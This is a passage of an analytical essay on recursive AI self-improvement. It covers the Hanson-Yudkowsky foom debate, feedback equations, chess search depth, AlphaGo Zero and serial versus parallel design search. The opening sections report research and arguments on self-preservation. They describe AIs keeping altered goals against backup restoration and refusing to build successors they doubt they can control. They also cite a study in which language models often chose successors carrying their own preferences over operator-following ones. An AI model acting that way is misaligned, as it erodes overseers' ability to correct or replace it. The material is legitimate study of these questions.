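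In their mathematical analysis, *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) find that the option to self-modify is harmless only if the agent foresees what its modifications will do and judges the future by its current goals. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) considers agents that optimize imperfectly and have incomplete knowledge, as any real system would. Such an agent could misjudge an edit and change its goals by accident.

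Self-editing may still be less likely to change an AI's goals than training a new model from scratch, because the AI could make small changes and test each one. A commenter on Manheim's post expects that the first AI to match a top human researcher could become much more capable without much change to its values, perhaps just by choosing new study material for itself. Faster hardware carries even less risk, though Salib thinks that a large gain in speed could also change a system's priorities. Backups help only if someone else decides when to restore them, because an AI whose goals had changed would have reason to keep the new ones. Self-editing therefore still carries some danger, which depends on how much an edit changes and how well the AI can predict the result.

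Salib predicts that progress will level off around human ability if AIs have any say, because seeing the risk is easier than solving alignment. But other commenters on Manheim's post point out that companies could train refusals away, and that an AI might go along because a competitor's AI would do the work anyway. One describes a tabletop exercise in which people playing the AIs refused to build superintelligences that they doubted they could control, which is only weak evidence about how real systems would behave.

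In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained versions of five language models on short dialogues that defined "I" as the model's weights, the running process, the model family, the model's goal or its preferences, depending on the version. The dialogues expressed no wishes or intentions. The researchers then told each model that it had developed a more capable successor that would replace it, and asked how to configure the successor.

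In 96 percent of answers, the original models chose a successor that follows the operator, and in 4 percent they chose one trained as their own continuation. The versions that identified with their family, goal or preferences chose a continuation in 43 to 48 percent of answers. Those that identified with their weights or the running process, which a new model would not share, chose one in about 10 percent.

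In another scenario, where the successor's configuration could not be changed later, even the original models chose a successor with their own preferences in about 98 percent of answers, as one would expect from Salib's argument. However, all these choices were hypothetical and made from a list, and Hao and Ho did not test whether the models would act the same way with real control over a successor's training.

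## Recursion as strong and sustained feedback

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated how fast recursion could make AI improve, a question that doesn't depend on whether a successor counts as the same self. They argued in blog posts and comments in late 2008, later collected in the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for a single AI quickly improving itself from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance of this at less than 1 percent, and Yudkowsky put it at more than 10 percent. Their estimates differed mainly because Yudkowsky expected recursion to break with all past trends.

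Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that improves a set of tools, uses the better tools to improve them again, and plans to continue until it can dominate most industries. He pointed out that such loops are common. One tool helps people improve a second, which helps them improve a third, which helps them improve the first. These loops contribute to ordinary growth, and bursts of mutual improvement usually end quickly. Hanson counted no more than three in human history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. To argue that a self-improving AI would be different, Yudkowsky had to explain what its loop had that UberTool's lacked.

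### A loop through the thinker

In two posts, "Cascades, Cycles, Insight" and "Recursion, Magic", Yudkowsky initially defined recursion as a loop that feeds back into the design of the machinery that does the thinking. The posts distinguish it from other things that can suddenly speed up progress. In a cascade, one development leads to a different one, as when farming led to trade, trade to records of debts, and those records to writing. A cycle repeats the same step, with each round's output going into the next, as with reinvested profits. An insight such as calculus makes a whole range of problems easier. "Magic" stands for whatever a smarter designer will think of that people cannot foresee.

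A third post, "Recursive Self-Improvement", explains this with a series of levels. When a programmer writes a chess program, the program is at the object level, the level of particular problems. The programmer uses knowledge of chess, general problem-solving methods, and the brain's own ways of processing information. Natural selection designed the brain, so Yudkowsky puts natural selection at the top level, which he calls metacognitive. Writing a better chess program does not improve the programmer's brain, but when the seed AI improves its own memory algorithm, it changes the thinker, so the top and bottom levels become the same.

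Hanson asked why only changes to mental architecture should count as recursive. Many inventions let people deliberately change something they could not change before, and each opens up new ways to grow. Yudkowsky later wrote that people have to accept that inventing agriculture is different from rewriting one's own code before they can argue about whether the two would have similar effects. That is reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether the effects would be similar, because a system can rewrite its own code and still improve very little with each round.

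### From a total to a rate

Yudkowsky's second answer was a change of equation, which he explained most fully in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (Yudkowsky, 2008). Take a quantity y that depends only on time, y = F(t). Adding recursion means replacing this equation with

dy/dt = F(y),

where dy/dt is the rate at which y grows. In the first equation, the clock alone determines y. In the second, the present size of y determines how fast it grows. If F multiplies its input by a constant A, the first equation gives a straight line, y = At. The second becomes dy/dt = Ay, and its solution grows exponentially, in proportion to e^(At).

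The substitution is a pattern and can mislead if taken literally. In one version of the example, a bond pays $10 a year, so the total received is y = 10t. Putting y in place of t gives dy/dt = 10y, which would mean an interest rate of 1,000 percent. The constant has to change from dollars per year to an interest rate.

Yudkowsky also told Hanson that the recursive version will be slower than the original if F has diminishing returns, but this is not generally true. If F is the square root, the original version, y = √t, reaches 10 when t is 100. The recursive version, dy/dt = √y, starting just above zero, follows y = t²/4 and reaches about 2,500 by then.

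The bond example shows what the second equation requires. A friend earns $100,000 a year and spends all of it. On your advice, he invests $10,000 in a ten-year bond that pays $500 a year, and plans to buy another when it matures. He spends the $500 each year, but claims to be using recursion because he has used his earnings to increase his earning power. His total earnings after t years have risen only from 100,000t to 100,500t, which is still a straight line, just half a percent steeper, because nothing he earns later will make the bond pay more.

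Next he offers to buy a $100 bond every year. This repeats, but the amount is fixed, so finding $10,000 would make no difference to his later income. It would if he regularly invested half of any money he found. Investing 0.1 percent of everything he earns would also create a real loop, but an extremely weak one. Yudkowsky calls feedback sustained if it keeps happening, and strong if an extra gain has a large effect on later gains.

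Finally, the friend starts with $100,000 in bonds at 5 percent and reinvests 80 percent of the interest. In the first year he receives $5,000, spends $1,000 and reinvests $4,000. The next year he receives interest on $104,000 and ends with $108,160. The equation is dy/dt = 0.8 × 0.05 × y = 0.04y, and with yearly payments he has $100,000 × 1.04^t after t years. His holdings double about every 18 years and reach about $711,000 after 50, compared with $100,000 if he had spent all the interest.

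### Loops that run down

Yudkowsky used a number from nuclear physics, k, to describe loops in which improvements lead to more improvements. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of them split other atoms. In a reactor, k is the average number of further splits that each split causes. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. In the first self-sustaining reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, k was only 1.0006, yet the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. For self-improvement, k is roughly how much further improvement each improvement brings. Yudkowsky did not expect an AI to grow as smoothly as a reactor, because each improvement has to be a new invention.

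A compiler that optimizes its own source code normally has a k of zero, which Yudkowsky compares to buying a single bond. He makes an exception for a compiler that runs out of time before it finishes searching for savings, because a faster version would get further. Suppose the first pass makes such a compiler 20 percent faster, and each gain brings another gain a fifth as large, so that k is 0.2. The loop never stops, but it soon adds almost nothing. The total gain is 20 percent, then 24, then 24.8, and it never passes 25 percent.

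Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat built in the 1980s, had a more promising loop. Its rules of thumb included rules for inventing and changing rules, which it could apply to themselves. For example, it started with a rule to investigate extreme cases and from it developed a rule to investigate cases close to the extremes. It designed fleets for the war game Traveller and became champion without having played a human before. Yudkowsky called it more recursive than people or natural selection because it could change even the rules that changed its rules. But these changes led to too few further changes, and the program stopped improving even though Lenat helped remove bad rules.

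Yudkowsky blamed Eurisko's lack of insight. Hanson complained that this ignored Lenat's own explanation, which had led Lenat to start Cyc, a project to give computers an enormous store of everyday knowledge. Whatever the cause, Eurisko met Yudkowsky's first requirement, a loop through the thinker, and still ran out of improvements.

Hanson's real-life candidate for UberTool was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to make people better at intellectual work, including building better computers. His team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. In his reply, "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive", Yudkowsky argued that cutting and pasting text is easier than retyping it, but most of the work of writing is thinking of what to write. If Engelbart overestimated typing's share of the work tenfold,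 an expected gain of 20 percent would be only 2 percent. A small team also gets most of its technology from the rest of the world. If it makes only 1 percent of the advances it uses, a 50 percent gain in its own productivity speeds up its progress by half a percent.

Yudkowsky had suggested that computers made office workers only 10 percent more productive, and Hanson doubted that the gain was so small. Yudkowsky answered that the relevant gain is the part that goes into making better tools, and that office work contributes little to it. He thought things might have gone differently if every mouse click had raised Engelbart's IQ by one point.

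### Changing the gain from outside

No one had measured k for Engelbart's team or for Eurisko. The example of the $10,000 from the sky suggests a more direct test, in which the accumulated gain is changed from outside to see how much the rate of progress changes. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky applied this test to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. He used the term loosely to refer to growth in computing power and assumed a doubling time of 18 months.

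Moore's law is arguably already recursive, because engineers at the chipmaker Intel use computers to design chips. Suppose that in 2008 they had received computers from 2018, in sealed boxes so that they could use the machines without learning how they worked. If computing power were what held the engineers back, the doubling time might fall to 1.8 months. Yudkowsky guessed that it would be 17 months, and 19 months if they had to use computers from 1998 instead. He had never worked at Intel, but he supposed that it spent far more on salaries and factories than on computers for its engineers.

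Computing power that doubles every 18 months grows about a hundredfold in ten years. By Yudkowsky's guess, that hundredfold increase would speed up progress by only about 6 percent.

### Engineers who run on their own chips

Yudkowsky then imagined that the engineers, their customers and the rest of the economy are all software running on the chips the engineers design. Robots give them hands and senses that speed up equally. He stressed that this scenario is unrealistic and leaves out the more interesting possibility of smarter engineers, since its engineers are ordinary people who run faster.

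In the ordinary world, computing speed s grows exponentially with time, s = R(t) = e^t, with time in suitable units. "Time" here could mean calendar time or the time researchers spend thinking and experimenting. People think at a constant speed, so the two have always increased together, and the history of Moore's law fits both. Yudkowsky thought research time was the more likely cause.

For engineers who run on chips, the two come apart. Let t be calendar time and y the time that the engineers experience. If progress depends on research time, then s = R(y) = e^y. Chips that are s times as fast let the engineers live through s years in every calendar year, so

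dy/dt = s = e^y.

To solve this, move everything that contains y to one side, e^(−y) dy = dt, and integrate both sides. The result is −e^(−y) = t − C, where C is a constant that depends on the starting point. Rearranging gives

y = −ln(C − t).

The speed is s = e^y = 1/(C − t), which grows without limit as t approaches C. The first doubling takes 18 months. The engineers then run twice as fast, so their next 18 months of work take 9 calendar months, and the 18 after that take 4.5. The sum 18 + 9 + 4.5 + … never exceeds 36 months. This calculation keeps the speed constant between doublings. If the chips improve continuously, as in the equation, the limit is about 26 months.

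Infinite speed is physically impossible, so R must level off somewhere. But the simulated engineers would still get past obstacles in less calendar time. Suppose a problem would have stalled chip technology for ten years in the ordinary world. The simulated engineers would also need ten years of their own time to solve it, but at 256 times human speed, that would take about two weeks.

With chips from six doublings ahead but no new knowledge, these engineers would work 64 times as fast in calendar time. Their rate of progress rises in proportion to computing power. Yudkowsky called this a strong positive feedback loop and contrasted it with the case of engineers who only use computers.

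### What limited Intel

Yudkowsky had invited anyone from Intel to correct him. Jed Harris, a former employee, replied in the comments that progress probably depended nearly linearly on computing power. Engineers have to find the slowest paths through a chip and use physical simulations to check their fixes. Better simulations let them work with smaller safety margins, and computing power usually limits the simulations. Clusters of older machines could not easily replace faster ones, because software that divides its work among many processors is hard to write and even harder to change.

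Harris gave Yudkowsky a rough estimate that Intel could go through a design cycle hundreds of times faster with computers from ten years ahead. He was less certain about manufacturing because making transistors smaller takes a lot of physical experimentation, so he cautiously assumed that extra computing power would have no effect on it. Since manufacturing limits how many transistors fit on a chip, Intel would probably have used the computing power to try much more radical designs. With far less computing power, it would have had to stay conservative, and new designs would have appeared much more slowly.

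Yudkowsky admitted to Harris that he had not known how much chip designers relied on physical simulation. He was wrong about chip design, but Harris's estimate does not clearly refute his guess about Moore's law. On Harris's cautious assumption, transistor counts would have grown at about the same pace as before. The same outside change could have a huge effect or almost none, depending on which kind of progress one measures.

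Harris also mentioned that design cycles had stayed about the same length while chips became hundreds of times more complex, because the extra complexity used up the extra computing power. Engineers may therefore need each new generation of computers just to keep up. Steady progress can thus depend on strong feedback, since taking the new machines away could slow engineers down a great deal, even though the arrival of new machines never visibly sped them up.

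### Whether computing already improves itself

Tim Tyler, another commenter, had argued that the computer industry was already improving itself, and Yudkowsky used the Intel example to argue against a simplified version of this view. Tyler replied that the test covered too small a system. Intel's chips may do little for Intel directly, but they help the people who write its design software, build its monitors and create the online resources its engineers use. Intel benefits from this in turn, but the test would not measure those benefits because only Intel's own offices would receive the sealed computers.

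In the essay *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*, Tyler describes people and machines as one system that already modifies itself. Machines do more and more of the programming, and Tyler expects people to drop out gradually as they review the machines' code less often. Tyler also counts companies as self-improving systems.

Tyler was right about the size of the system. A fair test would give the newer computers to everyone whose work affects chip design, which would be most of the economy. His other arguments are weaker. He thought that we would not see steady technological progress unless we were part of a self-improving system, but a fixed designer can also produce steady progress. He also pointed out that nobody could design a modern processor without computers. This shows that designers need computers, not that better computers would speed up their work. Designers also need electricity,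 but doubling their supply would not help them.

### Two definitions and a comparison

Hanson objected to the word "recursive" itself. He said that if one defines it as accelerating growth, it is an open question whether any particular case is recursive, including that of researchers who work on speeding themselves up. One can instead define it as a loop of growth factors that each encourage the next, he said, but growth in such a loop may or may not accelerate.

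A process can meet either definition without meeting the other. In the compiler with gains of 20, 4 and 0.8 percent, each improvement leads to the next, but the gains shrink. A laboratory can also speed up without a loop if an outside funder doubles its budget every year. Hanson added that Yudkowsky's equation left out factors that even the simplest economic models of growth include.

Yudkowsky rejected both definitions and repeated that adding recursion means replacing F(t) with F(y). Hanson replied that an equation either contains this change or does not, so calling Engelbart's tools "not recursive enough" made no sense. He also noted that the discussion of Intel contained no differential equations, and suspected that Yudkowsky had returned to loops of growth factors.

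Hanson had a point, because Yudkowsky had used "recursion" to mean redesigning the thinker, a change of equation, and strong feedback. Each of these can occur without the others. Eurisko rewrote its own rules but had weak feedback. The simulated engineers have very strong feedback, but nobody redesigns their minds, which only run faster.

Yudkowsky then tried defining recursion as "something by which one version of a system differs from another", rather than as something true or false of a single system. He would ask which of two possible Intels exists, instead of whether Intel is recursive. In the first, having much more or much less computing power would transform the pace of progress, and better computers would be a plausible cause of the exponential growth in Moore's law. In the second, it would make only a small difference, and the growth would need another explanation, perhaps that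 Intel spends whatever it takes to achieve a certain multiple of improvement and no more.

In the last comment of their exchange, Hanson said he did not see what separated a "tremendous" effect from a "fractional" one, except perhaps in a very simple model. This is a good objection to using the test as a definition, because someone would have to choose the dividing line. But the test can still measure feedback strength, which is how much a given gain in ability changes the speed or size of the next gain.

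If recursion means strong and sustained feedback, whether a chain of AI models is recursive becomes a matter of degree. If an older model replaces the newest one as designer, the strength of the feedback in that round is how much worse or later the successor is. The difference may be small even if the newest model is far more able, for instance because the developers are waiting for chips. It may also be large in one round and then disappear, as when a model finds a single big saving in the training software. Two people could agree on all these results and still disagree about whether to call the chain recursive, because one requires stronger or longer-lasting feedback than the other.

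## What deeper search in game programs shows

For decades, faster computers let chess programs look further ahead and play better, even when their search method stayed the same. A skeptic can argue that a chain of AI models improves in the same way. Each generation would then be one more level of search, and a long chain would be a deep search rather than a new kind of process.

### Looking one move further ahead

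In a typical chess position, a player has about 35 legal moves. To look one move ahead, a program tries each of them and scores the resulting positions, for example by counting the pieces on each side. To look two moves ahead, it also tries each of the opponent's replies. The positions form a game tree that branches at every move. If each position allows b moves, looking d moves ahead means scoring about b^d positions.

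The program then works back from the ends of the tree. On the opponent's turns, it assumes the opponent will choose the reply with the lowest score, and on its own turns it chooses the move with the highest. Suppose the replies to one move lead to scores of 5 and −3, and the replies to another lead to 1 and 2. The first move is worth −3 and the second is worth 1, so the program plays the second.

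With b = 35, the program scores 35 positions to look one move ahead, 1,225 for two, 42,875 for three and about 1.5 million for four. A fifth move multiplies the count by 35, to about 52.5 million. If a computer can score N positions in the time available, it can look log N / log b moves ahead, so depth grows only with the logarithm of computing power. Doubling the computer's speed adds about a fifth of a move. If speeds double every 18 months, it takes nearly eight years to gain one extra move.

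Pruning saves much of this work. Suppose the program has found the move worth 1 and is examining the other one. As soon as it finds the reply that leads to −3, it can stop examining that move, because the opponent could choose that reply. The standard method, alpha-beta pruning, never changes the search's final value. If the program always tries the best moves first, it has to score only about 2 × b^(d/2) positions. That is about 2,450 positions for a search four moves ahead and about 3 million for one eight moves ahead.

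At best, pruning lets the same computer look about twice as far ahead. Each extra move still multiplies the work, by about 6 on average instead of 35, so depth grows with the logarithm of computing power.

### A chain of models as a deeper search

In the analogy, model 1 has many possible successors, each of which has many possible successors of its own. Building model 5 means going four levels down this tree.

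The analogy fits in one respect: each step depends on the one before. A program cannot examine the fifth move of a line until it knows the position after the fourth, and model 2 cannot help build model 3 until it exists. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, calls this "serial causal depth". For example, nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine, or the transistor before electricity was discovered.

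A chess program, though, has to examine every branch that it cannot rule out, while a company chooses one successor and continues from there. If developers tried 35 designs in each round and kept the best, ten rounds would take 350 trials. Examining every possible line of ten successors would take 35^10 trials, or nearly 3 million billion. A chain is therefore more like the moves a player actually makes than the calculation before a move. Keeping only the best design in each round can miss one that looks poor at first but would have led to much better ones, which is the kind of design lookahead is meant to find.

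The analogy also fails, more importantly for recursion, because the chess program does not get better at searching as it goes deeper. After searching four levels, it has more information about the position, but it generates, scores and prunes moves at the fifth level by the same rules as before. In a chain with a changing designer, the model produced in the fourth round conducts the search for the next design in the fifth.

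This contrast is a little less sharp in real chess programs. Many search one move ahead, then two, then three, and use the best moves from each search to decide what to try first in the next. Better ordering allows more pruning, so the shallow searches reduce the computation needed for the deeper one. But this feedback can't help more than perfect ordering would, and it doesn't change the program's rules.

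### Why people and programs improved differently

In 2008, Michael Vassar, who later became president of the Singularity Institute, commented on this difference under Yudkowsky's post "Recursive Self-Improvement". He wrote that over a wide range of chess ranks, people seemed to gain about the same amount of skill from each additional stretch of training, while programs needed exponential speed-ups to make the same gains, which he found bizarre.

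Yudkowsky replied that the programs searched the raw tree of moves, which gives logarithmic returns, while people learn the regularities of chess and so get linear returns from practice. He thought this was true even of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, although it did not rely purely on brute force. The programs overtook people anyway because human engineers kept making computers exponentially faster.

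Yudkowsky considered this a common pattern and gave natural selection as another example. Suppose an improvement requires three mutations that are useless separately, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring. The chance that all three occur together is one in a billion billion. An engineer who understood the goal could make the three changes one at a time.

Neither gave figures, but the explanation is plausible. Practice changes how a person searches, while a faster chip only lets a program do more of the same search. The exponential part of the programs' progress came from engineers whose work did not depend on how well the programs played chess.

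If improving AI were like searching the raw tree, a chain of models might soon stall. Yudkowsky sets out this argument in the 2013 paper, although he rejects it. In the argument, an AI puts work w into improving itself and gets a return of log(w). It adds this return to its original work, which gives a new return of log(w + log(w)), and repeats the process. With w = 100 and natural logarithms, the first three returns are about 4.61, 4.65 and 4.65, so adding each return to the original work barely increases the next one.

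A writer at Princeton's technology policy center, CITP, gets a less drastic result from a similar assumption. If intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, then after time T it has grown roughly as T log T. Between T = 1,000 and T = 2,000, this slightly more than doubles, from about 6,900 to about 15,200. Growth never stalls, because each gain adds to all the earlier ones, but it is only slightly faster than linear. The equation has the form that Yudkowsky called recursive.

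The writer finds it very plausible that designing machines has diminishing returns like those in chess, but acknowledges that nobody knows. Yudkowsky argues from human evolution that large gains in intelligence don't require exponentially more hardware. Human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and he attributes most of the difference in ability to better algorithms.

He also points out that computer chess depends on more than speed. A modern chess program on a ten-year-old computer does better than a ten-year-old program on a modern computer, although far more effort goes into improving chips than into improving chess programs. This weakens the analogy with deeper search, since a chain of models could improve the search method as well as run it for longer, but it does not show that the models would keep finding better methods.

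### What a rating measures

Chess progress also looks linear partly because of how people measure it. Chess players and programs usually have Elo ratings, which predict the result of a game from the difference between two players' ratings. Ignoring draws, the odds that player A beats player B are

10^((A's rating − B's rating)/400).

A rating lead of 200 points means odds of about 3 to 1, 400 points means 10 to 1, and 800 points means 100 to 1. As Ord explains, the rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength. If a program gains 200 points every few years, its rating grows linearly, but its odds against an unchanging opponent roughly triple each time, which is exponential growth. Ord thinks it is unclear which description is better.

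Vassar's contrast between people and programs still holds, because both are rated on the same scale, but whether improvement is "linear" or "logarithmic" depends on that scale. Suppose each doubling of a program's speed adds 50 points to its rating. Ten doublings make it about a thousand times as fast and add 500 points, which gives it odds of about 18 to 1 against its old self. Its rating has grown with the logarithm of computing power, but its odds have grown much faster than that, though still far less than a thousandfold. Measured by odds, a person whose rating rises steadily with practice is improving exponentially.

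The Princeton calculation has the same weakness, because its unit of intelligence is undefined. If the quantity that grows as T log T were a rating, the odds of winning would grow faster than exponentially. A nearly straight growth curve is therefore weak evidence that deeper search brings little improvement.

### A program that learns from its own search

In some programs, searching does change the program itself. The best-known example is AlphaGo Zero, which the AI company DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go. A Go player often has 200 or more legal moves, so searching the full tree even four moves deep would mean examining over a billion positions.

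*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes a program that searches selectively with the help of a neural network. The network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The search follows a promising line of moves until it reaches a position it has not examined. It then runs the network on that position and uses the new estimate of who will win to update the average value of every move along the line.

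To choose which line to follow, the search adds a bonus to each move's average value. The bonus is proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it. A move with a probability of 0.4 that the search has tried nine times gets a bonus proportional to 0.04. An untried move with a probability of 0.1 gets a bonus proportional to 0.1, so the search will try it next if the two moves have equal average values.

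The search examines 1,600 lines for each move, which takes about 0.4 seconds. The moves it tries most often are usually much stronger than those the network would have chosen alone. The program plays against itself using this search, and training then adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

plus a small penalty for large weights. Here v is the network's estimate of the result and z is the actual result, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The sum runs over all moves, where p is the network's probability for a move and π is the probability that the search gave it. The first term is smallest when the network predicts the winner correctly, and the second when its probabilities match those of the search.

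Suppose the network gives a good move a probability of 5 percent, and the search raises that to 60 percent after examining what follows. Training moves the network's own probability toward 60 percent, so the next search can use more of its 1,600 lines to explore what comes after that move. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes a loop in which the updated network goes back into the search algorithm, the player gets stronger, and the process starts again.

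At each stage, the best version so far generated games in batches of 25,000. To replace it, a new version had to win more than 55 percent of 400 test games. The program started from random play, and after 36 hours it overtook the version that had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol. After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat that version by 100 games to 0.

DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days. Silver and colleagues compared it with its predecessors, allowing five seconds per move:

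| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, network without search | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals online in 2017 | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |

The network alone looks no moves ahead, yet it came within 89 Elo points of AlphaGo Fan, which used search and ran on 176 graphics processors. The network had learned from millions of earlier searches. Searching with the finished network added 2,130 points to its rating. Under the Elo formula, that gap means odds of about 200,000 to 1 in favor of the version with search, which is far too lopsided to check by playing the two versions against each other.

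DeepMind extended the method with AlphaZero, announced in December 2017, which learned chess, the Japanese game shogi and Go with the same algorithm. MuZero, which followed in 2019, learned its own model of each game without being given the rules. Volunteers now train open-source programs of this kind, including Leela Chess Zero for chess and KataGo for Go.

### Whether self-play counts as RSI

In a discussion of *Introspective RSI vs Extrospective RSI*, one participant says that self-play is "just a way to generate data", not RSI. In this participant's view, an AI could use the data for RSI, for example by remembering which lines of reasoning had worked, or by analyzing its games for weaknesses and testing fixes, but merely using the data to adjust the weights would not count. Another participant counts self-play as RSI because it is a feedback loop, which makes it recursive, and the training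 doesn't come from an external source, which makes it self-improvement.

The second argument is insufficient, since ordinary iteration also feeds results back, and in Go the rules that decide who won do come from outside. But the first argument leaves out that the data gets better because the player that generates it gets better. If the untrained network had generated the games for the hundredth round, the next network would have been much weaker, so by that test the designer had changed.

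However, the player is only part of the designer. The rules, the goal of winning, the search algorithm, the network's layout and the training procedure stayed the same throughout each run. A stronger Go player produces better games to learn from, but it is no better at inventing a learning algorithm.

People made those other improvements. To compare network designs, Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same set of games. Replacing the older type of network with a newer one raised the program's rating by more than 600 points, and combining two separate networks into one added about 600 more. Self-play could not have made either change, because it only adjusts the weights of an existing network.

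In one small exception, the developers used the network from the three-day run to retune the search settings before the 40-day run. That network helped change the procedure for the next run, although people had decided which settings to tune. MuZero also moved the rules of the game from the fixed part of the system to the learned part, but people still chose its goal and training procedure.

Yudkowsky, in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, does not treat the program as a case of self-improvement either. He emphasizes that in about two years, Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being far better than any human. He attributes this to improving and simplifying the architecture, and concludes that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM". If he is right, a sudden jump in ability is not evidence of recursion.

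It may also be hard to repeat such a jump outside games. Yudkowsky acknowledges that Go is a closed system that allows self-play, but notes that people still took centuries to learn to play it well. A computer can play millions of games in days and score each one perfectly. A company comparing two training methods has to run experiments, which cost far more than a game of Go and give less certain answers.

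One forum commenter thinks self-play fits the "self" in recursive self-improvement (RSI) better than automated AI research does. The commenter still considers automated research the more powerful form of RSI, because self-play cannot change the model's architecture and so eventually levels off. Go also limits improvement, since no player can do better than perfect play. A model that does AI research could change the architecture and the training procedure, both of which people had to design for AlphaGo Zero.

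## Many designs at once or one after another

A company with more chips can test more designs at each step, as well as run more steps. A skeptic can use this to argue that the order of the generations does not matter. Model 10 is a file of numbers that could in principle have been written before anyone built model 1. A designer with enough computing power could have written out all the candidate files, tested them side by side and kept the best. That single search would find anything the chain could find. On this view, calling the chain recursive adds nothing, because its order only records how a company with limited hardware worked through the candidates.

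This argument has no standard author, but the economist Trammell (2026) rejects a similar one in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. The argument he rejects is that, given enough chips, one could run every possible experiment at once and select the best result. Trammell answers that a model with 10 trillion weights would have 2^(10 trillion) possible versions, even if each weight were a single bit. With today's technology, a structure that could store them all would be so large that light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

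This rules out testing every possible model, but a company might do as well by testing 1,000 promising designs at once as by building ten generations.

### Two ways to spend a thousand tests

A simple calculation shows how much the order can matter. Suppose a designer makes candidates by changing a parent design at random, and each candidate's gain over its parent follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. About two-thirds of candidates fall within one point of the parent, and about one in 740 beats it by three points or more. Gains add, so a design that gains 2 points over a parent that had gained 3 is 5 points ahead of the start. Assume also that tests measure gains without error and that later generations vary as much as the first.

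The expected score of the best of N candidates is

μ + σ × a(N),

where μ is the average, σ is the standard deviation and a(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, use this formula to study groups of AI agents. For large N, a(N) is roughly √(2 ln N), which grows extremely slowly. The exact values are about 2.5 for 100 candidates and 3.2 for 1,000.

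If the designer tests 1,000 variants of one parent, the best variant gains about 3.2. If the designer instead tests 100 variants, keeps the best, tests 100 variants of that one, and continues for ten generations, the total gain is about 25.

The designer would need far more candidates to gain 25 in a single round. Solving the rough formula for N gives N ≈ e^(g²/2) for a gain of g, which is about 10^136 when g is 25. The exact calculation gives about 10^138, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Extra candidates from the same parent help only if they come from the rarest end of the bell curve, whereas each new generation starts with a new bell curve centered on the last winner.

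Spreading the same 1,000 tests over 100 generations of ten would gain even more, about 154. But if each round of tests takes a month, the 100 generations would take more than eight years, while the single wide round would take one month.

The order matters in this example, because nobody can modify the first winner until the first round has shown which candidate it is. But nothing in the example improves the designer. A plant breeder who grows 100 seedlings each year and breeds from the best one would also gain 25 in ten years if the seedlings kept varying as much, without learning anything about plants. The breeder is a fixed designer, so the advantage of working in generations does not show that a process is recursive.

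### When changes can be combined

The comparison so far handicaps the wide search by limiting each candidate to one change. If each of the 1,000 candidates carried ten random changes, their gains would have a standard deviation of √10, or about 3.2, and the best would gain about 10. Matching the ten generations would take roughly 5 × 10^14 candidates, which is still far too many to test but far fewer than 10^138.

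The designer could do even better by testing 1,000 single changes side by side and combining the ten best in one design. If their gains still added up, that design would be about 26 points ahead, slightly more than after the ten generations. The skeptic is therefore right about improvements that are worth the same whatever else has changed. Order matters when a later improvement works only on top of an earlier one, or when nobody would think of it without the earlier result.

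AI research probably contains both kinds. *AutoScientists (2026)* describes agents that tried to improve the training of a small language model. They split into three teams, which worked at the same time on the model's architecture, its training schedule and its optimizer (the rule that updates the weights). The teams needed 34 experiments to reach a level of performance that a single agent, trying one idea at a time, reached after 65.

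The teams found seven improvements in 93 experiments, while the single agent found none in 100. One of the seven only corrected the starting score for random variation. The other six changed different parts of the training recipe, and the single agent had never proposed the first of them. The teams tried a wider range of ideas and did not just finish the same work sooner, since the comparison counts experiments rather than hours.

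### Letting the designer improve

The worked example becomes recursive only if winning designs change how the next candidates come about. A better model might propose bolder changes, which would widen the spread of gains. It might also just make experiments cheaper, so that the company could test more candidates of the same kind. Starting again from 100 candidates and a standard deviation of 1, ten generations give:

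| Change from each generation to the next | Total gain |
|---|---|
| None | 25 |
| Spread grows by 10 percent | 40 |
| Spread shrinks by 10 percent | 16 |
| Number of candidates grows by 10 percent | 27 |

If the spread grows, the gain per generation rises from 2.5 in the first generation to 5.9 in the tenth. If it shrinks, the gain falls to about 1 by the tenth generation, and the total never passes 25 however long the chain continues.

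Adding candidates helps much less. If every generation could test ten times as many as the last, the first three generations would gain 2.5, 3.2 and 3.9, and the tenth, with 100 billion candidates, about 6.8. A better model that only lets its company run more of the same experiments therefore gives weak feedback. A model that raises the average quality of the proposals does more, because a higher average adds the same amount however many candidates there are.

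The spread can shrink even if the models are becoming better designers, because good ideas may be running out faster than the models improve at finding them. Suppose the spread shrinks by 10 percent a generation when the newest model does the designing, but would shrink by 20 percent if model 1 still did it. In that case, the models have become better designers, but the chain is still slowing down.

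### What has to wait

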